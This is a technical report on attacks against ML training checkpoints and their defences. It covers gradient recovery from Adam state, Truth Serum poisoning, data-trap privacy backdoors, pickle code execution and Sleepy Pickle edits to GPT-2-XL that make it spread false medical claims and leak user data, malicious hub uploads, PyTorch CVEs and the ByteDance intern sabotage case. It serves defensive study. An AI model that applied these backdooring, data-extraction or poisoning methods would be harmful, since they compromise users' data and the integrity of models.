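The selected text closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap to the real data, though it wasn't a copy of that data. In a separate test with Meta's Llama models, the selected documents shared no more vocabulary with the original set than random ones did, but a model trained on them was noticeably better. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real examples into the pool of public documents, the results improved, which suggests the method could help someone find leaked data in a large collection.

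The method had only the first and last checkpoints of the fine-tuning run, so it estimated the intermediate ones by interpolating linearly between the two sets of weights. A thief who had the real intermediate checkpoints could use them instead. Similar methods for images work better with several checkpoints, so the results for text might also improve, although nobody seems to have tested this on a stolen series of checkpoints.

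An attacker may also want to estimate a property of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of records that come from women, which *QuanText* (2026) describes as property inference. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) sets out two ways to do this with a fine-tuned language model. In one, the attacker has the model generate many samples and counts how often the property appears. In the other, the attacker trains similar models on data with known proportions, learns how the proportion affects their behaviour, and applies the result to the target. A defence that developers add late in training, such as the alignment in that paper's title, can't protect a checkpoint saved earlier.

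### What Adam's averages reveal

Adam's saved averages offer a more direct route to the data, at least on paper. The following is a derivation from Adam's update rule, not a tested attack on stolen checkpoints. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives the rule for AdamW, a widely used variant. If gₜ is the gradient at step t and mₜ is the running average after that step, then:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

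The setting β₁ is usually about 0.9, so each new average is nine-tenths the old average and one-tenth the new gradient. Someone with the checkpoints from steps t − 1 and t knows everything in this equation except gₜ and can rearrange it:

gₜ = (mₜ − β₁mₜ₋₁) / (1 − β₁)

For example, if the average for one weight goes from 0.020 to 0.023, the gradient was (0.023 − 0.9 × 0.020) / 0.1 = 0.05. Repeating this for every weight gives the whole gradient for that step. With plain gradient descent, the attacker doesn't need the averages, because each step changes the weights by the gradient multiplied by the learning rate.

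*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that training images can be recovered pixel by pixel, and text word by word, from gradients alone. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes a simple case in which a single unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a number called a bias. When a single example activates the unit, the gradient for the weights equals the example's input values multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input exactly.

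With a batch, the division gives a weighted average of every input that activated the unit, because the gradient combines the contributions of all the examples. An attacker can still search for a set of examples that would produce the same gradient, but the search becomes much harder as the batch grows. Large language models commonly train on batches of millions of tokens.

The time between saves mixes the data further. For two checkpoints k steps apart, applying the update rule k times gives:

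mₜ − β₁ᵏmₜ₋ₖ = (1 − β₁)(gₜ + β₁gₜ₋₁ + … + β₁ᵏ⁻¹gₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

The attacker can calculate the left side, but the right side is a weighted sum of k unknown gradients, which a single equation can't separate. Apertus and K2-Horizon used an interval of 250 steps. With β₁ at 0.9, that makes β₁ᵏ about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the older checkpoint adds practically nothing. The newer average is a blend of recent gradients, with about 99% of the weight on the last 44 steps. At 4 million tokens per batch, those steps cover 176 million tokens.

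The attack is therefore most plausible against fine-tuning that uses small batches and saves a checkpoint after every step, or against a backup system such as Checkmate, which copies the training state after each step. Rounding would also make the attack harder. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) notes that storing Adam's averages in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 would make checkpoints smaller. The lower precision would make the recovered gradient less accurate, because the attacker's subtraction magnifies rounding errors by up to 19 times when β₁ is 0.9.

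### Tampering that makes a later leak worse

An attacker who can change a run's inputs can make its later checkpoints reveal more about the training data. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Truth Serum* by adding examples to the data. In one experiment, they added eight images, about 0.02% of the dataset, designed to expose whether a chosen target image was also in it. This raised the attack's detection rate from 7% to 59%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both cases. In a text experiment, adding 64 sentences cut the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

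The attacker tries to make the model's output on the target depend on whether the original was in the training data. Adding many correct copies of the target wouldn't work, because the model would then recognise it either way. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the attack with a classifier that labels an image by a majority vote of the most similar images in its training data, for example the closest five. The attacker adds four exact copies of the target, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, plus a slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If the original is in the data, it and the four exact copies are the closest five, and the right label wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes its place and the wrong label wins. Neural networks don't classify by vote, so the attack is less certain to work on them.

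*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) applied the approach to facts about a whole dataset. An attacker who supplied 9–10% of the training data could infer with more than 90% accuracy how common a chosen property was. That is a large share of the data to control, but a company that trains a model jointly with others might supply that much legitimately.

Feng and Tramèr edited a pre-trained model so that, when a victim fine-tuned it, its weights stored some of the victim's examples. The edited model contains "data traps", units that only a rare input will activate. When an example activates one, the training step adds a multiple of that example to the unit's weights. The same step lowers the unit's output so far that no later example can activate it and overwrite the stored one. To recover the example, the attacker compares the unit's original and final parameters and divides the change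 in its weights by the change in its bias.

The trap closes only if the model mislabels the captured example. The attacker makes this very likely by connecting the trap to the model's output with a huge weight, which overrides the rest of the network for that example. With 100 possible labels, the chance of a wrong one is about 99%.

In Feng and Tramèr's tests, the traps captured dozens of examples. Images from an image model were grey but recognisable, and text from BERT, an older language model, included nearly perfect sentences such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" The edited models were less accurate than clean ones but still reached 83% and 78% on their tasks. Traps that fail to close can ruin the fine-tuning, and Feng and Tramèr reported only runs in which this didn't happen. They also assumed that the victim used plain gradient descent and updated all the weights. The traps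 might not survive a long run with Adam.

Someone could have used the write access in the Microsoft storage leak to deliver such a model, because people downloaded the image-recognition models in that account as a starting point for their own training. The safetensors format would have stopped a replaced file from running code, but not a data trap, which consists of ordinary weights. The attacker would still have needed to see the victims' finished weights to read the traps. By only sending inputs to the finished model, Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether a chosen example was in the fine-tuning data, and could recover a captured image from a very small network with fewer than 10,000 queries.

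The same attack could work inside a company. Someone who can write to checkpoint storage could alter a model just before fine-tuning, then use a read-only credential to copy the fine-tuned model. Another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen et al., 2024) recommends that model developers publish a checksum, or hash, of each model. This would expose an altered copy posted by someone else, but not a backdoor that the developer had planted.

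### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the result of training. The mathematical definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set of possible results O, it requires:

P(result is in O, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result is in O, given D′) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, one example can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

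At each training step, DP-SGD, the standard method, scales down any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the batch's total. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one example was in the batch. The usual proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, so the guarantee covers all the checkpoints in a run together. It also covers Adam's averages if Adam receives only the noisy gradients, since the subtraction described above would then recover only a noisy gradient. But it doesn't cover raw examples in a saved buffer or a process image. It also weakens when several examples contain the same information, because the bound for a group of k examples is kε rather than ε.

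Experiments with several checkpoints suggest that some developers took a risk when they accepted a large ε on the grounds that real attackers see much less than the assumed attacker, who sees every update. Jagielski and colleagues used their attack to measure how much private training leaked. With two versions of a model, they demonstrated a leak within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical maximum at several settings. Earlier attacks on single models had left a gap of five to ten times. Feng and Tramèr came close to the maximum with access only to the finished model, because they had tampered with the starting model.

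The protection can make a model much less accurate. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small language model with DP-SGD, the share of next words it predicted correctly fell from about 23% to 11.9% at ε = 5 and 13.3% at ε = 111. The canary's differential score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 and 0.0021 respectively, so the attack failed, but the models were predicting little more than the most common words. Limiting each example's gradient separately also took a lot of extra computing. These figures come from small models in about 2020 and are a poor guide to how much accuracy a large run would lose today, or how much extra computing it would need.

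A leaked checkpoint could also undo the protection through its saved random-number state. The noise in DP-SGD usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose current state determines the random-looking numbers it produces next. Someone with that state and the training software could reproduce the noise for later steps, subtract it from the noisy gradients and recover the unprotected ones. Many generators can also run backwards, which would expose the noise from earlier steps. This is inferred from how the noise is generated and is not a reported attack. Large batches and infrequent saves would still mix the contributions of many examples, making them harder to separate.

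Restarts create a related problem. If a run resumes from the same checkpoint twice but skips a faulty batch the second time, it may add identical noise to the gradients of two different batches. Subtracting one noisy gradient from the other then removes the noise and leaves the difference between the original gradients. Developers can avoid both problems by drawing the privacy noise from a separate cryptographic generator and leaving its state out of the checkpoint, but a resumed run would then use fresh noise and no longer reproduce the original run exactly.

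## The PyTorch loader and checkpoints that run code

Someone who can write to checkpoint storage may also be able to run code on the machines that load the files, because many checkpoints are at least partly in pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. PyTorch, the library behind most large training runs, uses pickle in its standard save files, and its developers have spent several years restricting what those files can do.

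### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out in order and keeps its intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Zhou, in *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024, shows the instructions in a small harmless file that rebuilds a table of words and their numbers. Without the bookkeeping, they are:

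1. Make an empty dictionary, which is a table of names and values.
2. Put the name "sym2idx" on the stack.
3. Import OrderedDict, a dictionary that keeps its entries in order, from Python's standard library.
4. Call it, which makes a new ordered dictionary.
5. Fill the new dictionary with words and their numbers.
6. Store it in the first dictionary under "sym2idx", and stop.

The danger is in steps 3 and 4. Some objects are too complicated to rebuild from simple values, so pickle lets a programmer specify a function that rebuilds the object, and its inputs. Plain pickle doesn't check which function the file names, so an attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command. Python runs the command with all the permissions of the program that opened the file, even if the user never runs the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues,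 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

The code can also run before any weights load. Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* describes a test on a checkpoint loader in Merlin, NVIDIA's software for building recommendation systems. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) Python reached the researchers' command before the weights and ran it, so checking the weights after loading would have been too late.

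### When every worker loads the same checkpoint

On a cluster, one altered file could run code on many machines at once. NVIDIA's checkpointing library uses PyTorch's pickle-based routine for the random-number state, the position in the data and the state of the step scheduler, which tracks the run's progress. Each worker has its own files for the first two, but there is only one scheduler file, so every worker presumably reads it when the run resumes. If an attacker altered that file and the library loaded it without restrictions, a run the size of Apertus, with one worker per GPU, would start up to 4,096 copies of the attacker's code.

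Each copy would run inside a training process, where it could reach that worker's share of the weights, the current batch and any storage credentials in the environment variables. Clusters resume automatically, so nobody would have to open the file by hand. If the attacker's code crashed the run, the restart could load the same file and run the code again. This scenario is inferred from how the software works.

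A checkpoint can also run code after it leaves the cluster. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch Lightning, a popular library that handles the routine parts of training. One of the library's tools merges a checkpoint's shards into a single file of 32-bit weights, and it unpickled the shards as it read them. If an attacker had altered a checkpoint, perhaps by stealing and returning it, an engineer who used the tool to prepare that checkpoint for evaluation would have run the attacker's code on whatever machine they were using.

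### Sleepy Pickle

Most pickle attacks target the computer that loads the file, but the code in a pickle can also target the model. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes "Sleepy Pickle", a technique that the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2024. The attacker adds a small program to a file that contains a genuine model. When someone loads the file, Python rebuilds the model and the added program changes some of its weights in memory. The file still contains the original weights, but the user is running a different model.

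Trail of Bits tested this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. The researchers used a method for editing individual facts in a model to work out which weights to change, and the altered model generated the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The edit left the model's other knowledge intact and changed so few weights that the program could add less than 0.1% to the file's size. The program checked the computer's time zone before making the change, so an attacker could alter the model only for users in one region.

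Two further tests replaced parts of the model's code instead of its weights. One altered model recorded its users' private data and returned it to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word. The other added malicious links to its summaries of web pages.

Comparing the whole file's hash with a trusted one would reveal the attack, and so would comparing the weights in memory with those in the file, but comparing the stored weights with the original ones would not.

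A training run could make the change permanent by continuing from the altered weights and saving the result in its next checkpoint, which could be a safetensors file with no code in it. The attacker's file might be gone by the time anyone noticed a problem. Trail of Bits tested finished models, though, so its results don't show how well such an edit would survive further training.

Trail of Bits points out that the added program can change a model from any pickle file loaded alongside it, not only from the model's own file. In a checkpoint like NVIDIA's, code hidden in the scheduler file could therefore alter weights that the library had just loaded from safetensors.

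### Malicious files on public hubs

Malicious pickle files have appeared repeatedly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* examines several uploads from one account. They had the .pth extension common for PyTorch files, but three were between 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. Loading the files downloaded and started a program that let its operator control the computer remotely. The attacker built the program with VShell, a remote-control tool known from other attacks, and hid the server it contacted behind a Cloudflare service. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Rapid7 doesn't identify any victims.

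Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, looked for such files systematically. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in an isolated process and monitors its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to a server. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 models from that site.

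Many of the 41 were apparently security researchers' tests, but Ali and Case classed two as real malware. One collected information about the computer and sent it to an outside server. The other opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker send it commands. Because the victim's computer starts the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The second file went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times before they found it. Some of those downloads may have come from scanners, and downloading a pickle file is harmless until someone loads it, so the number of victims could be from zero to 108.

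These files were models on a public site, not checkpoints from inside a training cluster. Such a file would most likely reach a cluster through a fine-tuning run that starts from a downloaded model. The writable Microsoft storage account could have supplied such a file.

### PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch's main protection is a setting called weights_only, which its developers added as an option in version 1.13 in late 2022. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, mikaylagawarecki explains that the setting replaces the part of the loader that carries out pickle instructions with a version that imports nothing and calls only the functions on a short list. The list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary arrays of numbers. If a file requires anything else, loading stops with an error, and the user can either add the missing function to the list or turn the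 restriction off.

PyTorch 2.6 turned the restriction on by default. To show that the old default was unsafe, mikaylagawarecki cited an attack in which a ByteDance intern had put code into checkpoints. In the release announcement, PyTorch called the change an important security improvement that would break compatibility with existing programs. Training scripts that had never specified the setting became safer when their owners upgraded.

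Before version 2.6, a malicious file could run code even if the user had turned the restriction on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes the flaw, which affected version 2.5.1 and earlier and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found the flaw and noted in his report, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's own documentation had treated the restricted mode as safe.

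The flaw apparently involved TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model together with a small program for running it. The loader passed TorchScript files to a separate routine that the restriction didn't cover. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and changed the default. Scripts that added the setting but still ran on an older version remained vulnerable.

Another flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader didn't properly check some instructions and descriptions of stored data, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. The weakness was in the code that enforces the list of permitted functions, so shortening the list wouldn't have helped. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had recorded no exploitation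 as of 30 January.

Fixes take time to reach users. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 in September, yet Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Training clusters may lag too, because a container image usually pins the PyTorch version and a team halfway through a run of several months has good reason not to change it.

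### Training libraries that bypassed the restriction

PyTorch's restriction protects only files loaded through it, and training libraries have often bypassed it or turned it off. For his 2024 talk, Zhou reviewed 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face. He found 58 unsafe pickle calls in 15 of them and could exploit six by following the site's normal instructions for using a model.

Some of the later flaws involve files that hold no weights. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability catalogue, describes a flaw in the training tool in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library. The tool loaded the saved random-number state without asking for the restricted mode, so an altered random-number file could run code with PyTorch versions older than 2.6. An engineer who examines the weights carefully might still overlook that file.

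PyTorch Lightning had two flaws besides the one in its merging tool. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31221* reports that Lightning's usual function for loading a checkpoint didn't turn on the restriction in versions 2.6.0 and earlier. (Lightning's version numbers are separate from PyTorch's.) The other flaw could be exploited even with the restriction on. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58659*, Lightning read the name of a Python module from the checkpoint's saved settings and imported it, which runs the module's code. The restriction didn't prevent this because PyTorch correctly treated the name as harmless text.

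Developers can also fix one loading call and miss another. MONAI, a medical imaging library, used the restricted mode in one place but loaded checkpoints unsafely elsewhere, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025). Flair, a text analysis library, deliberately turned the restriction off because its models wouldn't load otherwise. HiddenLayer reported a code-execution flaw in Flair's loading function in February 2026.

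Researchers showed these library flaws in tests or by reading the code. The flaws matter because a company could install the latest PyTorch and still run an attacker's code through another library.

### What safetensors prevents

A more thorough solution is to store weights in a format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face says in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that it created safetensors because people needed a way to share weights in files that couldn't run code. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header, written in a plain-text format called JSON, lists each array's name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is the arrays' numbers.

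For example, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 33,554,432 bytes, so its start and end positions must be that far apart. The loader checks the description and copies the bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so if an attacker writes a command in the header, the loader treats it as text. A mistake in the loader could still let a malformed file corrupt memory, as happened with PyTorch's restricted mode. However, Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has been through independent security audits.

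Pickle remains common despite this. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in pickle. Developers who switch to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. People who fine-tune a safetensors model may also add a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with training settings stored in pickle.

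Training checkpoints such as NVIDIA's also mix the two formats, storing optimizer shards in PyTorch's own distributed format. That format includes a metadata file that describes all the shards, and software has commonly read this file with pickle. An attacker needs only one of these files to load without restrictions, however much of the checkpoint is in safetensors.

Safetensors also doesn't protect the values of the weights. Someone with write access could save the bleach edit from the Sleepy Pickle test directly into a safetensors file, and the file would load normally.

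### Scanners compared with loading policies

If a file is still in pickle format, users can scan it before loading it or limit what it can do while it loads. Most scanners look for functions on a denylist of those known to be dangerous. Restricted loaders such as PyTorch's use an allowlist and refuse every function that isn't on it. A denylist scanner misses attacks that use functions its developers haven't thought of, and a restricted loader can reject a harmless model because it uses a function that isn't on the allowlist.

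Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce those rejections with PickleBall, which generates a separate allowlist for each type of model. It reads the source code of the library that created the model, starting from the definition of the model's class. It then traces the types of all the parts the model can contain and records which functions Python needs to rebuild them. The resulting policy has one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.

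PickleBall then enforces the policy while the model loads. If the file tries to import something the policy doesn't allow, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder. This lets a model load when the blocked import is only needed for something the program doesn't use, such as an old training note.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Ali and Case later ran ModelShield and several scanners on the same set. The table combines the results of both studies.

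| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught or blocked, of 84 | Harmless models wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist scanner | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Denylist scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Scanner with several kinds of check | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | One allowlist for all models | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each type of model | 84 | 51 |

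Both allowlists blocked every malicious model, but PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted mode. The difference came from four libraries whose models the restricted mode couldn't load at all. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 15 of 51 from a recent version of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Many of the YOLO failures happened because the models used inconsistent names for the same functions, which seems fixable. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy and added less than a millisecond to a typical load, so speed isn't much of an obstacle.

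ModelShield detects harmful models better than its score suggests. Of the 37 malicious models it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and many only printed a message. Five more needed software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case had added it. A more serious weakness for checkpoints is that ModelShield might miss Sleepy Pickle, which can change weights in memory without opening a suspicious file or connecting to a server. It might also miss a program that does nothing during the test because it is waiting for a particular time zone. An allowlist would stop either attack if it blocked the function that starts the added program.

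Scanners did worse on the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in 2026. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of them, compared with 94% of the malicious models in the older collection. ModelScan caught 29% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the set contains only models that ModelShield had detected. Even so, a scanner's results on a published collection may not carry over to new files.

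Trail of Bits considers both scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a determined attacker. That seems right for scanners but too harsh for allowlists. To get past an allowlist, an attacker has to find a flaw in the loader, as Ji'an Zhou did, or combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack of the second kind. The perfect score against their 84 malicious files doesn't rule one out, though, because those files weren't designed to defeat allowlists.

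Compatibility is probably the bigger problem in practice. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted mode would refuse to load. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. When a model won't load, the quickest fix is to turn off the restriction. Flair's developers did this for everyone who used their library.

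Training checkpoints may be harder for PickleBall than the finished models in its tests. Some of its failures involved training details, such as optimizer data, that a program had attached to a model after creating it, and checkpoints contain much more of this material. But a company that loads only its own checkpoints knows what its training software saves, so its engineers could write a short allowlist by hand and stop the run if a checkpoint refers to a function that isn't on the list.

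## The ByteDance intern case

An allowlist can stop a tampered checkpoint from running code, but it can't stop a colleague with access from editing the training software. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with his own team's training runs. A PyTorch developer later cited this attack as a reason to restrict what checkpoints can do when they load. The company, the intern and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did, and the claims involving checkpoints are among the least well supported.

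### What each side says

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal on 19 October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the intern had left in August. The company said his actions hadn't affected its products or its large models. It called reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", but gave no figures of its own.

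The company then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) and a public apology. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen describes an internal notice from that November accusing Tian of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Tian denied it. A company insider told the news service Yicai that Tian had blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. In December, an image-generation paper he had written with members of the same ByteDance department won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

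Anonymous accusers accused Tian of much more than the company did. In a notice that circulated in October 2024, they alleged that he had changed the random seeds, optimizers and data loaders in the cluster's copy of PyTorch, altered colleagues' weights, killed their processes and used checkpoints to gain access to machines. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, relays a similar claim from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, that the intern used a Hugging Face vulnerability to put destructive code into shared models. The claim is technically plausible because loading a pickle checkpoint can run code, but nobody outside the company has publicly verified it.

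Tian gave his own account in October 2026, after raising nearly $30 million for a start-up. Huxiu's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he admitted interfering with another intern's programs. He said the intern had taken other people's computing resources and stopped their jobs, and that complaints to the team's manager had changed nothing. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview, quotes him as saying he had acted in retaliation and would handle it more sensibly now.

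Former colleagues published a long technical report on the afternoon the podcast came out. Three people signed it, two of whom were joint first authors on one of the projects it describes. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* ("The two faces of Tian Keyu", 2026) retells the report in detail and notes that it is one side's account and that Tian hadn't responded to it.

| Who is speaking | How long it lasted | What he did |
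|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June to July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to disrupt a research project's training |
| Anonymous accusers, 2024 | About two months | Altered PyTorch and colleagues' weights, killed processes and got into machines through checkpoints |
| Named former colleagues, 2026 | March to July 2024 | Altered stored data, PyTorch and other training code on two projects, and killed processes |
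| Tian, 2026 | About ten days | Stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times |

The two sets of accusations agree on many points, but some of the same people may be behind both. In Huxiu's retelling, the 2026 report describes commands passed between machines through files on shared storage, but its list of tools doesn't include checkpoints that carried code.

### What the court decided

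The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to Huxiu. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. ITHome reports that Tian also lost all his wages from the internship. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the wages were a separate penalty.

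The press reports don't give the court's reasons. Stopping a colleague's programs would probably break an internship agreement even if Tian did nothing else, so the ruling is consistent with both his account and his accusers'. It establishes that he did something wrong at work, but not that he altered optimizers or data.

### Why the failures looked ordinary

The former colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. The model learned from pictures and from text features, lists of numbers that a language model had computed from the captions. The team kept these features in a shared folder. According to the report, Tian mixed random noise into them, so the model could no longer use the captions to learn about the pictures. The doctoral student in charge saw only that the model kept producing coloured noise. He spent weeks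 adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system, which were both plausible causes.

The alleged target then changed to Goku, a video-generation model trained on about 100 machines. Huxiu describes it as a strategic project with dozens of researchers. ByteDance had said the incident affected only a research project, which seems inconsistent with this account unless the company counted Goku as research.

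At first, Goku's runs stopped every two or three days, about as often as the team should have expected. At the failure rate per GPU that Meta saw with Llama 3, a cluster of 800 GPUs (eight on each of 100 machines) would fail about once every two and a half days. Later the runs lasted only two or three hours, so they were failing roughly 25 times as often as expected. Something was clearly wrong, but a bad network switch or a software bug could also have caused it. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the fault.

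The first two columns below follow the accusers' descriptions. The last two are inferred from how training software works.

| Alleged change | What colleagues would have seen | Innocent cause that looks similar | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to stored text features | A model that never learns to match pictures to captions | Poor settings, or files damaged in storage | Recompute some features and compare them |
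| Random seeds or data sampler changed | Results that nobody can reproduce | A seed that someone forgot to set | Log which examples each worker reads |
| Optimizer's update reversed on some workers | A loss that drifts upwards or suddenly jumps | A learning rate that is too high, or a faulty GPU | Compare hashes of the workers' weights |
| Gradients enlarged | Sudden jumps in the loss | A bad batch of data | Repeat the step with a clean copy of the software |
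| A process killed, or made to skip the exchange of gradients | A job that stops or hangs while hundreds of GPUs wait | A crashed machine or lost network traffic | Check system logs for a command that ended the process |
| Weights altered as they load | A resumed run that doesn't match the earlier one | A damaged checkpoint, or the wrong one | Compare the weights in memory with the file |

The sampler is the code that decides which examples each worker reads, so changing it poisons the data queue without touching the dataset. Normally every worker shuffles the list of examples with the same seed and takes a different share of the result. Suppose instead that 500 workers each shuffled with their own seed. A given example would then have a 1 in 500 chance of falling in any one worker's share, and the chance that every worker missed it would be:

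(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In one pass, about 37% of the data would go unread and about 26% would be read more than once. Every example would still be genuine, so the loss might fall much as usual. Huxiu reports that some examples were read dozens of times, which would require many passes or many restarts. The order of the batches would also change, which can alter the finished model on its own.

A reversed optimizer does damage more gradually. Suppose a weight is 0.500 and the correct update lowers it by 0.001. The worker with the reversed optimizer now has 0.501, while the others have 0.499. Workers exchange gradients but not weights, so the gap remains after the next step. The affected worker keeps computing gradients from the wrong weights and sending them to the others. In plain data parallelism, all copies of the weights should be identical, so comparing their hashes would reveal the problem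 after a single step. A GPU that made an arithmetic error would also fail this comparison, so a mismatch shows which worker diverged but not why.

### Telling sabotage from a fault

The Goku engineers isolated suspect machines and tested them one at a time, and Huxiu reports that the machines behaved normally. That was weak evidence that the machines were sound. If a job on 100 machines fails every two and a half hours and each machine is equally likely to be the cause, any one machine causes a failure about once every 250 hours. A 24-hour test of that machine would miss the problem about 91% of the time, whether the cause was sabotage or a loose cable. Some faults also appear only when many machines communicate.

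Engineers can learn more by running the suspect machine's container on a healthy machine, and a clean container on the suspect machine. If the failures move with the container, the hardware is probably fine. Engineers still have to wait for a failure, perhaps for days.

An engineer can find an altered file by hashing every file in the installed copy of PyTorch and comparing the results with the official release, even if the change takes effect only once in a million steps. According to the former colleagues, an inspection of this kind ended the search. Early on 30 July, an engineer looking through the container on one troublesome machine found that PyTorch's distributed sampler didn't match the official code. Ordinary code review would probably have missed this, since reviewers look at changes to the team's own repository and the altered file was in a library installed on the machine. The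 team later found the LlamaGen change, by contrast, in the history of its own code.

Engineers sometimes patch a library to get around a bug and forget to tell anyone, so an altered library isn't proof of sabotage either. In the former colleagues' account, the machine's login records pointed to a person, because they showed that only Tian and its regular users had logged in. When his manager asked why he had logged in, Tian said it was to study the code. The next day, colleagues found scripts in his personal directory that matched many of the faults they had been investigating.

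If the evidence is as the accusers describe it, it is strong and hard to reconcile with five interventions in ten days. But the public has only their account of it. Login records show who was on a machine, but not necessarily what they did there. And if permissions were loose enough for an intern to change a colleague's machine, other people may have been able to write to his directory, although nobody reports that this happened. A log of the commands he ran would help settle the matter, as would rerunning a job that had failed, once with the altered library and once with a clean one, to see whether the change caused the failure.

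### An insider's login

Firewalls, passwords and encryption are designed to keep strangers out, but an intern on the team has legitimate access. The storage system can't distinguish a helpful edit from a harmful one if the same account has permission to make both.

The alternative is to give each person less access. In *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, Lv cites an industry insider who blamed the incident partly on a lack of "permission isolation", which means limiting people to the systems and files they need. The same person recommended real-time monitoring for unusual activity, but acknowledged that it takes a lot of money and coordination between departments. Separate permissions also slow research teams down, because colleagues reuse each other's data and log in to each other's machines to help with a crash.

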